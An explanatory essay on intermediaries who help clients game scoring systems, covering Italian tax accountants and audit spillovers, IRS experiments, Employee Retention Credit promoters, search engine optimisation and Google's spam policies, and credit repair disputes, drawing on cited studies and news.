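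Publishing the threshold left accountants with less to sell. They could still advise on the chance of an audit for someone who declared less, but some seem to have got this badly wrong. Santoro and Fiorio put the true probability at around 4%, but mention anecdotal evidence that tax consultants had spread the idea that an audit was "automatic". If clients believed this, the error would have helped the agency by frightening them into declaring the threshold.

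Italy replaced the scheme from the 2018 tax year with "synthetic indices of fiscal reliability" (ISA), which score each business from 1 to 10. Businesses with high scores get benefits such as protection from some kinds of check. Since 2024 the agency has also offered many of these businesses a two-year deal in which they pay tax on an income the agency proposes.

### What accountants can learn from audits

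Under the Studi di Settore, the threshold was public, but the way the agency picked returns for audit was not. *Tax Professionals* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the accountants study, explains why this gives accountants an advantage. Only about 1.7% of returns led to an audit, so a sole trader could expect one roughly every 60 years and would learn almost nothing about the rule from experience. Accountants pool their clients' experience without setting out to, and one with 31 clients, the average in the later study, would see an audit about every two years.

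The 2020 version covers every sole proprietor in Italy who filed through an accountant between 2007 and 2013, except for a few groups, such as people with negative incomes. The data include about 4.7 million sole proprietors and 107,069 accountants. Around 97% of sole proprietors used an accountant. Each return carried the accountant's code, so Battaglini and colleagues could track people who switched accountants. They could also see who had been audited and how much income the audit had uncovered. Inspectors found evasion in about two-thirds of the returns they audited.

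Researchers have trouble drawing conclusions from audit data because agencies target people they suspect. In Italy, two bodies start audits. The Revenue Agency selects returns using data in its central tax registry. The Guardia di Finanza, a military police force, also uses what its officers learn in the field, and has run campaigns against dentists, funeral homes and a ski resort. Battaglini and colleagues had access to the registry data, so they could control for what the Revenue Agency knew and treat the remaining variation in whom it audited as random. They excluded the Guardia di Finanza's audits, about 3% of the total.

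To check this, they compared the sectors and provinces of audited and unaudited taxpayers in the following year. After controlling for the registry data, they found that the two groups looked alike for the agency's audits but not for the police force's, which would be expected if only the police used extra information. The comparison used averages for whole sectors and provinces, so it could have missed a tip about a single business, and the agency did not share its exact selection algorithm. Treating the agency's audits as close to random still seems reasonable here.

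Battaglini and colleagues first found that people's evasion resembled that of their accountant's other clients. When the average evasion of those clients was one standard deviation higher, a person hid about 2.7 percentage points more of their income, which is 8% of the average. The researchers then replaced each person's accountant with a random one from the same province who had clients in the same sector. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the link was statistically significant in only 0.4% of the runs. Local habits or trade customs would have produced a link with the random accountants too, so the resemblance had something to do with the actual accountant.

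### Evaders choose similar accountants

One explanation is sorting: people who want to evade tax look for accountants who will tolerate it. Italian accountants are not liable for their clients' evasion, so they risk little by tolerating it. Battaglini and colleagues tested for sorting by looking at people who changed accountants. If sorting occurs, these people should move to accountants whose clients evade about as much as their previous accountants' clients did.

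Among about 672,000 taxpayers who changed accountants, those who left an accountant with more evasive clients tended to choose a new one whose clients also evaded more, though the link was modest. A difference of ten percentage points in evasion among the new accountant's clients went with a difference of about half a point among the old accountant's clients.

People who leave an accountant voluntarily might do so because of an audit, which would confuse the comparison. So Battaglini and colleagues looked separately at 350,839 switches that people made because their accountant had closed, and could measure evasion on both sides for 206,064 of them. The link was about twice as strong in this group, at one point for every ten. They also compared movers' own past audit findings with the record of the clients they were about to join. Among people who had to switch, this link was again about half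 a point for every ten, and still statistically significant.

These figures probably understate the sorting. The agency audited fewer than four returns per accountant on average over the whole period, so each accountant's evasion rate is a rough estimate, which tends to weaken the measured link. However, a retiring accountant may recommend a like-minded colleague, which would produce the same pattern without a deliberate choice by the client. Battaglini and colleagues rejected the explanation that bad accountants were simply making the same mistakes for all their clients, because people who moved tended to end up with another accountant whose clients evaded.

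Battaglini and colleagues suggest that a tax agency should learn which accountants attract evaders and audit those accountants' clients more often. According to the 2019 version of their paper, the Italian agency was already doing something similar, since it tended to audit clients of accountants with above-average records of evasion. However, the choice of accountant is weak evidence of evasion, since many honest people use the same accountants as evaders, often because they are nearby (an average accountant has 62% of their clients in the same municipality).

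### News of an audit travels through the accountant

The other explanation is that accountants pass on what they learn. To test this, Battaglini and colleagues compared each person's reported income across years. People reported 7.5% more income in the year after their own audit, and 1.5% more in the year after an audit of at least one other client of the same accountant.

The rise was larger, about 3.5%, when the audited client was in the same line of business. Clients were also about six percentage points less likely to leave an accountant if another of the accountant's clients had recently been audited. Battaglini and colleagues think clients value accountants who pass on news of audits, but they also mention that some clients may fall for the gambler's fallacy and believe that someone else's audit makes their own less likely.

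A placebo test helps rule out other channels. If people were responding to neighbours' accounts of the audits or to an announced local crackdown, audits of a nearby accountant's clients should have had the same effect. Battaglini and colleagues matched each person with a random accountant from the same province who resembled their own in clients' sector, number of clients or record of evasion. They ran the test 1,000 times for each type of resemblance, and between 97.6% and 99% of the runs showed no significant effect.

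An audit's effect on the audited client's reported income faded, while its effect on the accountant's other clients lasted. Over three years, an audit raised the audited client's reported income by a total of 11.9% of one year's income and each fellow client's by 2.0%. Audited clients reported an average income of about 29,300 euros, so their increase was roughly 3,500 euros each. The accountant's other 30 clients had an average income of about 18,600 euros, so their increase was only about 370 euros each, but together it came to about 11,200 euros, more than three times the audited client's increase.

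That ratio applies to an accountant with a single audited client. For the whole country, Battaglini and colleagues estimate a direct effect of 1,315 million euros and an effect on other clients of 731 million, or 56% as much. The ratio is lower because the calculation includes almost six audits per affected accountant, and it counts the direct effect of every audit but the effect on other clients only once per accountant. If a second audit among the same accountant's clients adds little new information, the agency could get more from its audits by spreading them across more accountants.

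An agency that chooses audits only for the money they uncover would overlook how many other people hear about them. Using the Italian data, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues later found in *Refining public policies with machine learning* that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 39%. But if the algorithm picked many clients of the same few accountants, fewer people would hear about the audits.

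The 2.0% figure is uncertain for two reasons. It comes from the most cautious version of the estimate, and a version with fewer controls gives 10%. More importantly, it compares years when an accountant had an audited client with years when the accountant had none. An accountant who sees no audits may tell clients that the risk is low, and they may then report less, so part of the 1.5% rise could reflect lower reporting in years without audits. The study shows that accountants spread news about enforcement and that this news changes what people report. It can't show whether people would report more or less without an accountant, because almost everybody in Italy had one.

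### An American experiment with letters and visits

*Heard it Through the Grapevine* (Boning, Guyton and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on employers in the United States, who must regularly pass on the income and payroll taxes they withhold from wages. An IRS algorithm had flagged 12,172 firms as at some risk of falling behind, but not enough to make a visit routine. The IRS randomly assigned each firm to receive an informational letter, a visit from a Revenue Officer or no contact. Firms that the algorithm flagged again in the next quarter got a second letter or visit.

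An IRS visit raised firms' tax payments by an estimated 276% in the following quarter, and payments were still nearly double after a year. A letter raised them by 34%, but only for one quarter. The percentages are so large partly because Boning and colleagues used a logarithmic measure, which gives great weight to firms that go from paying nothing to paying something. Among firms the IRS did not contact, 58% paid any tax, and visits raised that share by 12.9 percentage points.

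Visits also seem to have affected other firms that used the same tax preparer. On average, each visited firm shared a preparer with around 24 others, and these paid 2% more in the next quarter. This increase is close to the Italian figure of 1.5%, but it was statistically significant only at the 10% level and was not detectable after that quarter. Letters had no detectable effect on a preparer's other clients, and visits had none on firms in the same postal area or on clients of other preparers at the same tax preparation company. If the 2% increase is real, the effect seems to have spread only through the individual preparer.

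In money terms, the side effect was much smaller relative to the direct effect in the United States than in Italy. Boning and colleagues estimated that a visit brought in about $108,000 from the visited firm and about $14,000 from the preparer's other clients, a ratio of 0.13. The difference is mostly due to the direct effect. The IRS visited firms that were already behind on their payments and had a lot to catch up on, while the typical Italian taxpayer adjusted an annual declaration by a few per cent. Subsidiaries of visited firms also cut their own payments by about 7 to 9%, perhaps to free up cash for the parent company.

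Revenue Officers' visits affected a preparer's other clients and letters did not, perhaps because a visit is unusual and the preparer may have to deal with it in person. In both Italy and the United States, clients appear to have paid more after their accountant or preparer had seen enforcement firsthand.

### Do tax practitioners lower compliance overall?

Neither study compares people who have a practitioner with people who don't. Reinganum and Wilde (1991), in *Equilibrium Enforcement and Compliance in the Presence of Tax Practitioners*, approached that question with a model in which taxpayers, practitioners and the tax agency all respond to one another. The model's practitioners only make dealing with tax cheaper or easier, and have no special knowledge of how the agency picks its audits.

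The model has four types of equilibrium. Taxpayers and the agency may both prefer that taxpayers use practitioners, or both prefer that taxpayers prepare their own returns. In the other two types, only the agency or only the taxpayers want practitioners involved.

Reinganum and Wilde think the last type of equilibrium matches reality. It arises when practitioners are efficient enough to be worth hiring and face low penalties for a client's noncompliance. In this equilibrium, people who use practitioners comply less, and the agency sensibly responds by auditing them more. The higher audit rate is therefore not evidence that the agency is prejudiced against practitioners or that practitioners attract audits to innocent clients.

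The conditions fit Italy quite well, since accountants there are not liable for their clients' evasion and nearly everyone hires one. The result also suggests that, for an agency worried about practitioners, raising the penalties they face is a more direct tool than secrecy. The model leaves out pooling, so it cannot explain the rise in compliance that followed news of other people's audits. The Italian evidence on sorting and on news suggests that accountants can both raise and lower compliance at the same time.

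### Promoters of the Employee Retention Credit

Firms that sold Employee Retention Credit claims in the United States used a cruder method, sending the IRS more claims than it could check. Congress created the credit in 2020 to pay employers for keeping staff during the pandemic. It was worth up to $26,000 per employee across 2020 and 2021. In general, an employer qualified if a government order had fully or partly shut it down, or if its receipts had fallen sharply. Employers could claim for past quarters by amending their payroll tax returns, and had until April 2025 to do so for 2021.

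Many promoters charged a share of the refund, which made weak claims worth submitting. Suppose a promoter spends $1,000 preparing a claim for $200,000 and keeps 25% if the IRS pays. The promoter makes money on average if the claim has more than a 2% chance of success. The client pays little or nothing up front but must repay the money if the IRS later finds the claim was wrong. These promoters needed to predict only that the IRS would pay many claims before looking at them closely.

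By September 2023 the IRS had received about 3.6 million claims, and it stopped processing new ones that month. In June 2024 it reported on a review of more than a million claims worth about $86 billion. It rated 10% to 20% of them as highest-risk, with clear signs of error, 60% to 70% as an unacceptable risk, and only 10% to 20% as low-risk. These ratings were not final decisions, so they do not show how many claims were invalid. But they do show that by then the IRS could learn little from a claim alone, and employers with good claims had to wait in the same queue as everyone else.

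The flood of claims also gave the IRS some evidence, because those that promoters had produced in bulk tended to share the same faults. The agency listed these as warning signs, such as claiming for every possible quarter or citing government orders that did not qualify. It also let employers who had received money they were not entitled to settle by repaying 80% of it, a discount that allowed for the promoters' fees, provided they identified the advisers who had helped them. More than 2,600 applied in the first round, disclosing about $1.1 billion in credits. The IRS had to give up part of the money to find out who the intermediaries were, whereas in Italy every return had included the accountant's code from the start.

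In July 2025 Congress barred the IRS from paying any remaining claims for the last two quarters of 2021 that employers had filed after 31 January 2024, whether or not the claims were valid. The same law introduced a $1,000 penalty for each time a promoter fails to take proper care in checking a client's eligibility, which is small beside a percentage fee on a large refund. The IRS now has six years to challenge claims for those two quarters, so in 2026 many of the promoters' former clients could still receive a demand for repayment. For a claim filed in January 2024, that risk lasts until January 2030.

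## Search engine optimisation

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the business of moving a client's pages up a search engine's results. Unlike a tax adviser, who can help one client without setting back another, an SEO consultant can raise one page only by pushing others down. One consultant described the first page of results to the researcher Malte Ziewitz as the "war zone of the ten blue links". In the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures*, Ziewitz cites an estimate that American spending on SEO reached $2.74 billion in 2014. In a 2010 survey of 1,500 advertisers and agencies, cited by Berman and Katona, 90% used SEO and 81% bought adverts beside the search results.

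### How links became a proxy

A search engine is meant to put the most useful page first, and the obvious proxy for usefulness is whether a page contains the words someone typed. But the page's owner writes those words and can repeat them as often as they like.

Links looked like better evidence of a page's quality than its own text because they came from other people. A gardening teacher, for example, has little reason to send her readers to a bad seed catalogue. In the late 1990s Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, based their ranking method, PageRank, on this idea. Each page has a score and passes on 85% of it, split equally among the pages it links to. A page with a score of 10 and 17 links therefore adds 0.5 to the score of each page it links to. A link is worth more if many other pages link to the page it appears on, and less if that page links to many others.

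Ranking pages by their links worked well while people linked for their own reasons. Once a link could raise a page's ranking, website owners could charge for it. Adding a link takes a minute, and software has difficulty distinguishing paid links from free ones. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, a page's links then reflect its owner's gaming ability as well as the page's merit.

The best-known case is J.C. Penney, an American department store. During the 2010 holiday season, its pages suddenly rose to the top of Google's results for general searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "furniture". *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) recounts that many irrelevant pages were linking to the store. *The New York Times* exposed the scheme in February 2011. Google cut the store's rankings sharply, and J.C. Penney fired its SEO contractor. Google's software had apparently counted the links through the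 busiest shopping weeks of the year, although a person looking at the linking pages could see that they had nothing to do with furniture.

Google allows paid links because advertisers buy them for ordinary reasons too, but its spam policies require the seller to tell Google, with a tag, to give the link no credit in its rankings. Visitors can still click on a tagged link, so an honest advertiser loses nothing, but a buyer who wants a higher ranking gets nothing for their money. The rule therefore separates the two kinds of buyer, at least where sellers know and follow it. It also makes an untagged paid link harder to excuse as an innocent advert.

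### What consultants sell

Ziewitz lists three main services: editing a page's text to bring out certain keywords, restructuring a website so that search engines can read it, and building links from other sites.

The second service often helps the search engine. If a restaurant's menu exists only as a photograph, Google may not detect that the restaurant serves ramen. A consultant who adds the menu as text supplies that information, and Google publishes its own advice on making such sites readable. Cloaking, which means showing one page to the search engine and another to visitors, is at the other extreme. Google's example is a site that shows the search engine a page about travel destinations and users a page about discount drugs. Link building falls in between, because the same consultant may persuade a journalist to write about a client one week and buy links the next.

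Consultants also need to predict how Google ranks pages, which they do by watching where many clients' pages appear and what happens when something changes. Google's spam policies forbid automated queries made without permission, including those that only check a page's rank. The ban makes it more expensive for consultants to pool this data. It also hinders outsiders who want to check the quality of Google's results, since they need the same kind of data.

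### Where Google draws the line

Most of the rules in Google's spam policies depend on purpose. Google defines link spam as creating links "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings". Hidden text breaks the rules if its sole purpose is to influence the search engine, but text that unfolds when a reader clicks on it is allowed. Buying an expired web address is spam if the buyer mainly wants its old reputation. Google's examples include casino content on the former site of an elementary school.

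Software cannot observe a purpose, so Google has to infer it from outward signs, and consultants have to guess which signs it will use. Ziewitz gives the example of paying for links, which Google forbids, and paying to build an audience that then links to the site, which Google accepts. Both turn money into links, but members of an audience can decide that a site isn't worth linking to, so their links keep some of the information that made links useful. The distinction is much finer in other cases. A company breaks the rules if it sends someone a product in exchange for an article with a link, but apparently not if it sends the same product with no conditions and hopes for the same article.

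Ziewitz did an ethnographic study of how consultants in the United Kingdom reasoned about such cases in their daily work. According to Kozlowska, a sociologist at Microsoft, he concluded that they do a kind of "ethical work", constantly working out what is acceptable, and that this is a normal part of dealing with systems that score and rank people. He considers the idea of "gaming the system" too simple because it assumes that users are already divided into good and bad. Kozlowska also asks whether trading links is as bad when a struggling small business does it as when J.C. Penney does.

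An ethnography shows that many consultants do not know exactly what Google's policy allows, which helps to explain why clients pay for judgement as well as labour. It cannot show how often consultants break the policy. Consultants can test the limits of the policy, but Google has the stronger position because it writes the rules, decides the case and can remove a site from its results.

Under an older version of Google's link spam policy, Google might treat any links intended to manipulate rankings as spam. The newer version added the word "primarily". Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, presents the change as a way of making the text more concise. A consultant might reasonably read more into it, because the newer wording leaves room for mixed motives, and nearly every business that seeks links hopes they will help its ranking.

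### A year of product reviews

Many product review sites use affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader follows one and buys something. Readers want an honest comparison, but the site earns money from visits and purchases whether or not anyone there has tested the product. Reviews are therefore a likely place to find harm from optimisation.

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results of 7,392 searches of the form "best …", from "best headphones" to "best anvils", using product categories from two public lists. They saved the top 20 results for each search on 24 August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to 19 September 2023. They collected results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so the study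 in effect compares Google's rankings with Bing's.

The researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine, as a baseline. It ranks a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages, mostly by how well their words match the query, and nobody has a commercial reason to optimise for it. The researchers also classified the sites that appeared most often. They called a site spam if it consisted of seemingly machine-generated product lists with no real editorial content. Review farms mass-produced low-effort reviews but also had some editorial content.

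| | Google (through Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Spam, as a share of frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Review farms, as a share of frequent sites | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Authentic review sites, as a share of frequent sites | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, a majority of all search results use affiliate marketing, but the body of the paper supports this only for high-ranking product reviews. The shares of site types are rough because they are based on 30 to 62 sites per search engine. The two people who classified the sites at first disagreed about nearly a quarter of them, often over whether a site was a review farm or an ordinary magazine, and settled these disagreements in the site's favour.

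Bevendorff and colleagues then compared pages by search position, averaging all the pages that appeared in first place, all those in second place, and so on to twentieth. Across these 20 averages, the correlation between position and the number of affiliate links was −0.99, so pages closer to the top had steadily more of them on average. Higher pages were also longer, easier to read, more structured and more repetitive. The researchers took the repetitive wording as a sign of low quality or mass production.

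The correlation of −0.99 was calculated from averages over thousands of pages. Averaging removes the differences between individual pages, so even a weak trend can look almost perfect. The researchers themselves say that nobody could use these features to predict where a particular page would rank.

### What changed during the year

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking software during the study. After the August and September 2022 changes, several spam sites disappeared and the major sites became less prominent. After later changes, the pages with the most affiliate links became less common in Google's results, then gradually more common again. Spam sites usually lasted only briefly. They often started as apparently legitimate review sites, then switched to pages of product listings copied from Amazon.

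The title of the paper asks whether Google is getting worse, and much of the news coverage took the answer to be yes. Bevendorff and colleagues' own conclusion is more mixed. They found that Google's results had improved somewhat over the year, in that they contained less affiliate spam. In the last two rounds of collection, Google had also begun to rank some affiliate pages lower. Until then each step down the results had gone with about 0.20 fewer affiliate links per page, and now it went with only 0.07 fewer. Bing improved more, from a worse starting point. Between February and August 2023 it reduced the number of affiliate links on its most heavily commercial pages by almost 70%. (The measure was the number that only one result in twenty exceeded.)

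However, the vocabulary of the pages became steadily less varied at all three search engines, which suggests that the text was not improving even as spam declined. The researchers thought the results most likely reflected a constant struggle, with spam entering and leaving as each side adjusts. They write in their introduction that search engines seem to be losing, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding of an improvement. A year is also too short to test the popular complaint that search was better many years ago.

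The study provides little evidence about cause. The researchers measured how optimised a page looked, not whether anyone had hired a consultant, and they did not measure bought links at all. Optimisation may have raised the affiliate pages' rankings, but a site that earns commissions can also afford to publish long, well-organised pages, which might rank well without any attempt to influence Google. Some of the measured features are also ambiguous, since a readable page with many headings could simply be a good page. ChatNoir's lower share of affiliate links may be because optimisers ignore it, or because it is worse at finding reviews, which made up 39% of its results and 54% of Google's.

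The evidence on the updates is somewhat better, because sites disappeared within two weeks of them. But with eleven updates in about a year, some disappearances would have followed an update by chance. The researchers could not tell whether Bing improved through its own work or because Google's updates drove some spam sites out of business.

### When optimisation can improve a ranking

Berman and Katona model only "black hat" optimisation, which raises a page's score without making the page more relevant. They found that it can still leave searchers better off.

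In their model two websites compete for the single top link. Each has a quality q, which the search engine cannot observe directly, and each puts a value v on winning visitors. The search engine gives each site a score

s = q + αe + ε,

where e is the effort the site puts into SEO, α is how much a unit of effort raises the score, and ε is the random error in the search engine's measurement. Effort costs the site e²/2. The site with the higher score gets the link.

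Both sites have a reason to spend money on SEO, but the one that earns more from visitors will spend more. If that is also the better site, its extra spending makes a random error less likely to put the worse site on top. If the worse site earns more, its extra spending makes it more likely to rank first. Suppose the better site is 0.2 points better, the search engine's error can be up to half a point in either direction, α is 0.5, and visitors are worth 2 to one site and 1 to the other. Without SEO, the better site wins the link 68% of the time. With SEO, it wins 80% of the time if it earns more from visitors, but only 46% of the time if the worse site earns more, which is worse than chance.

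Berman and Katona then add an advert next to the free link, which strengthens the case for optimisation. A searcher who finds a poor site behind the free link goes back and clicks on the better site's advert. The poor site therefore has no reason to spend on SEO, but the better site still does, because the free link saves it the cost of the advert. Optimisation now helps the better site even if poor sites earn more per visitor, provided that every site can afford the advert and searchers can easily keep looking.

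Search engine optimisation (SEO) can reduce a search engine's revenue by reducing the number of advert clicks it sells. Berman and Katona argue that search engines oppose SEO more because of this loss than because of any damage to the free results. Their model shows that this motive could exist, but not that it drives Google's policy. Google also has an obvious interest in keeping out spam.

They also found that a search engine gains most from fighting optimisation when it already measures quality well. A search engine that measures quality badly may do better to tolerate some SEO, because competition between sites corrects some of its errors.

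Product reviews do not seem to meet the conditions. In Bevendorff and colleagues' data, review pages with affiliate links had the least varied vocabulary, and every inspected page with more than 100 affiliate links belonged to a spam site. If varied text is even a rough guide to quality, the sites that try hardest to make money from visitors tend to be worse. Schultheiß and colleagues found a similar pattern for medical websites, where users judged the more heavily optimised pages to be less expert.

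Adverts probably don't solve the problem either. They help only if searchers can recognise a poor site, but someone who reads an unreliable review of a mattress may not find out until they have slept on it, and perhaps not even then. Berman and Katona themselves note that sites offering free content often cannot afford adverts, and many honest reviewers run such sites. Without adverts, the outcome depends on whether better sites earn more.

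Shops may fit the model better. A firm with a better product can often charge more for it, and a shopper can look at a dress and its price before buying. J.C. Penney sold dresses to people who searched for dresses, and its bought links may have harmed shoppers less than they harmed the competitors it pushed down the results. The model also covers only one round, whereas in practice search engines and optimisers keep responding to each other, so it can't capture the cycle of updates and recoveries that Bevendorff and colleagues observed.

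### Renting out a reputation

Google generally presumes a page is about as good as the rest of its website, so a new article in a good newspaper can rank well on its first day. A casino or a supplier of discount codes can therefore pay a respected site, such as a newspaper, to host its pages, where they can rank far better than they would on the company's own site. Consultants call this "parasite SEO". Bevendorff and colleagues found a hint of something similar in their data, where magazines seemed to be the most common newcomers among the top sites. They suggested that running a low-quality review section beside the main content was a lucrative business.

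Google introduced a policy against site reputation abuse in March 2024 and widened it that November. Human reviewers enforced it by pushing the offending pages down the results, which Google calls a manual action. Enforcement reached Germany in January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) quotes Christian Kunz, who writes a German SEO blog, as saying that outside companies' pages on news sites had disappeared from the top results of a search for discount codes. This is one person's observation of one search, but it suggests that a manual action could end a line of business almost immediately.

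Publishers complained that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews were honest business and ordinary sources of income for a news organisation, according to Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026). On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's spam policy under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the power of large technology platforms. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports the Commission's view that the policy appeared to hit "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". Google said it needed the policy to combat spam. Companies that breach the Act can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. By May 2026 Google had offered changes and interested parties were giving their views, according to The Star's *Google offers changes to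 spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026).

Google announced the outcome in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since 30 August, manual actions under this policy have not affected searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For those searches, Google may instead treat the rented section as separate from its host, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Elsewhere, Google still pushes the pages down. The Commission welcomed what its spokesman called the "repeal" of the policy and promised to monitor the new arrangement, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). By contrast, the Washington think tank ITIF counts the change as a cost of the European law in *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026).

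*Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) compares separation to the withdrawal of a subsidy and notes that a rented page may rank about the same under separation as under a penalty. Separation improves the quality of Google's evidence by removing a misleading proxy, the host's reputation, and it does not require Google to prove that anyone meant to mislead. It also does less damage when Google is wrong, because an honest section can still rank on its own merits.

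But separation deters less, because at worst a tenant gets the ranking it would have had anyway and wastes the rent. Google also says a separated section does not lose its host's advantage immediately, so a tenant can profit in the meantime.

The two remedies now run side by side, giving researchers the comparison group that Bevendorff and colleagues lacked. They could track the same searches from Paris and Chicago before and after 30 August to see whether rented pages return in Europe. However, Google finished rolling out a separate worldwide spam update less than two weeks before that date, which complicates the comparison.

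Google has also changed the test for what the policy covers. In an earlier version, which Search Engine Land quotes, the test was whether the host site had "close oversight or involvement", for example because the content came from its own staff or from freelancers working for them. The test is now how far the host controls the page. The policy lists four factors, none of them decisive: whether the page's design matches the rest of the site, whether its quality does, who appears to have written it, and whether nearly identical content appears elsewhere.

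A supplier that sells the same coupon section to 30 newspapers leaves a shared trace, because the same text appears on 30 websites. Google will probably leave a coupon section alone if the publisher has selected the offers, linked to them from its articles and taken responsibility for problems. It would probably act against an unsigned article about cannabis oil that was copied from an online marketplace and can't be reached from the host's front page. These examples help honest publishers, but they also give suppliers a checklist. Some will respond by doing real editorial work, which is what Google wants, and others by varying the wording.

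The Commission's intervention also gave sites better ways to contest Google's decisions. Google has promised to answer European sites' appeals quickly and explain its reasons in more detail, and eligible sites can take disputes to mediation. Site owners who receive an explanation have less need to pay a consultant to infer Google's reasons.

### Getting brands into AI-written answers

Search engines now also write answers with generative AI, and readers who are satisfied with an answer may never look at the links. Consultants have therefore begun trying to get AI systems to mention a client's brand or cite its website. Search Engine Journal, for instance, promotes an event on making local businesses more visible in AI search. Google has extended its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search engine.

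A client will find it hard to judge whether such a service works. Anyone can look up a search ranking, but AI systems can word their answers differently and mention different companies each time. Suppose a brand appears in 30% of the answers to some question and the consultant's work changes nothing. A client who asks the question once before the work and once after has a 21% chance of finding the brand missing the first time and present the second. The consultant could show screenshots of those two answers as proof of success.

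Few small businesses will run a proper test, because it takes far more answers and more work. To detect a rise from 30% to 40% reliably by the usual statistical standards, the client would need roughly 350 answers from before the work and 350 from after it. They would also need to track similar brands that had bought nothing, because the AI system itself may change in the meantime. Collecting that many answers from Google by machine without permission would break its rule against automated queries.

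Searchers may also lose warning signs when an AI system condenses highly ranked pages into a paragraph. Someone who opens a "best mattress" page can see that every product links to a shop and that the site is unfamiliar. The AI system's paragraph can repeat the page's recommendation without these signs.

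## Credit repair

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay their debts. FICO keeps the exact formula for its scores secret, so economists at the Federal Reserve built a model that closely imitates commercial scores. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes this model, which predicts whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 months. It first sorts people into those with no more than two accounts, those with more accounts and a serious blemish such as a bankruptcy, and everyone else. A separate formula for each group then adds up points for details of the person's credit record and converts the total into a rank from 0 to 100. Someone with a score of 25 is rated safer than about a quarter of the population.

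A FICO score depends mostly on whether a person has paid on time and how much they owe. Sax and Wang list the other factors as length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and mix of credit types (10%).

Several organisations share the enforcement. A lender refuses the loan, FICO writes the scoring formula, and three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) collect the proxies from lenders and debt collectors. The bureaus sell this information, and Americans cannot opt out. Credit repair firms can't change the formula, so they work on the data. Some dispute the bad entries in a client's record, and others arrange to add good ones.

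### One dispute, step by step

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets anyone dispute an entry in their credit report free of charge. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the person sends more information during that time. It must then correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify.

ProPublica (2026) followed the case of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado whose credit reports included a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. Her score had fallen by about 85 points, and she could no longer qualify to buy a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father. She disputed the debt with the bureaus.

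A bureau usually reduces a dispute to a short electronic form, with a code for the type of problem and copies of any documents, and sends it to the lender through a shared network called e-OSCAR. The lender's staff or software compare the form with the lender's records and reply that the entry is right, wrong or in need of a change. The bureau generally accepts the reply. This comparison catches mistakes introduced between the lender and the bureau. But if the lender's records name the wrong borrower, the lender will confirm the mistake.

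Sheppard disputed the loan twice without success. In June 2025 she complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator that forwards complaints to companies and publishes data on how they respond. All three credit bureaus answered that they had verified the debt, and none addressed her documents. In December she disputed it again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for the loan. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed her dispute had not come from her. It probably suspected that a credit repair firm had sent it, since such firms often write in their clients' names. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

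The bureaus have few people to read such letters. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to respond to disputes covering 38 million entries. If they had examined every entry themselves, they would have had about half a minute for each. TransUnion has added staff since then but would not tell ProPublica how many.

### Why mass disputes remove accurate entries

Credit bureaus must delete disputed entries that nobody can verify. This rule protects people whose lenders ignore their disputes, but filing many disputes can also remove accurate entries, even if no lender agrees that they were wrong.

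Suppose a lender can properly check 1,000 disputes a month and receives 1,000, of which 200 concern real errors. It can answer them all correctly. A credit repair firm then sends 4,000 more, all about accurate entries. If the lender checks 1,000 of the 5,000 at random, it will catch only about 40 of the 200 errors. The 4,000 unchecked disputes will concern about 160 errors and 3,840 accurate entries. If the lender lets the deadline pass, the bureau must delete all 4,000 entries, and other lenders lose about 3,840 accurate warnings. If the lender confirms them all without looking, the 160 errors stay on credit reports along with the accurate entries.

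Filing the same dispute repeatedly can also work. If a lender misses the deadline for 3% of disputes about accurate entries, a client who files the same dispute 12 times has a 31% chance of getting the entry deleted at least once. The deletion may be temporary, because the bureau can restore the entry if the lender certifies that it is accurate. Bureaus can also dismiss disputes as frivolous, and repeated ones are obvious candidates for dismissal. But Sheppard also sent repeated letters. In January 2025 Equifax agreed with the CFPB to stop automatically dismissing repeated concerns, which will help people in her position as well as firms that file the same dispute every month.

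Victims of identity theft have a faster route. Once a bureau receives a valid identity theft report, it has four business days to block the fraudulent entries and does not have to wait for the lender's answer. Victims need that speed, but it also attracts people who file false reports to get genuine debts off their credit files, a practice the industry calls credit washing.

### How many credit reports contain errors?

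The best evidence on errors in credit reports is more than ten years old. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study, researchers helped 1,001 people review their reports. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their score, and 21% got a bureau to change a report after a dispute. The score changed for 13%, and about 5% moved into a better risk class, which can mean cheaper loans. More than 200 million Americans have credit reports, so 5% would be over 10 million people.

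The FTC relied on the dispute system to decide what counted as an error, and that system makes mistakes in both directions. Some of the 21% may have had an accurate entry deleted because a lender did not reply. Other consumers, like Sheppard, may have had a real error that the lender confirmed as accurate.

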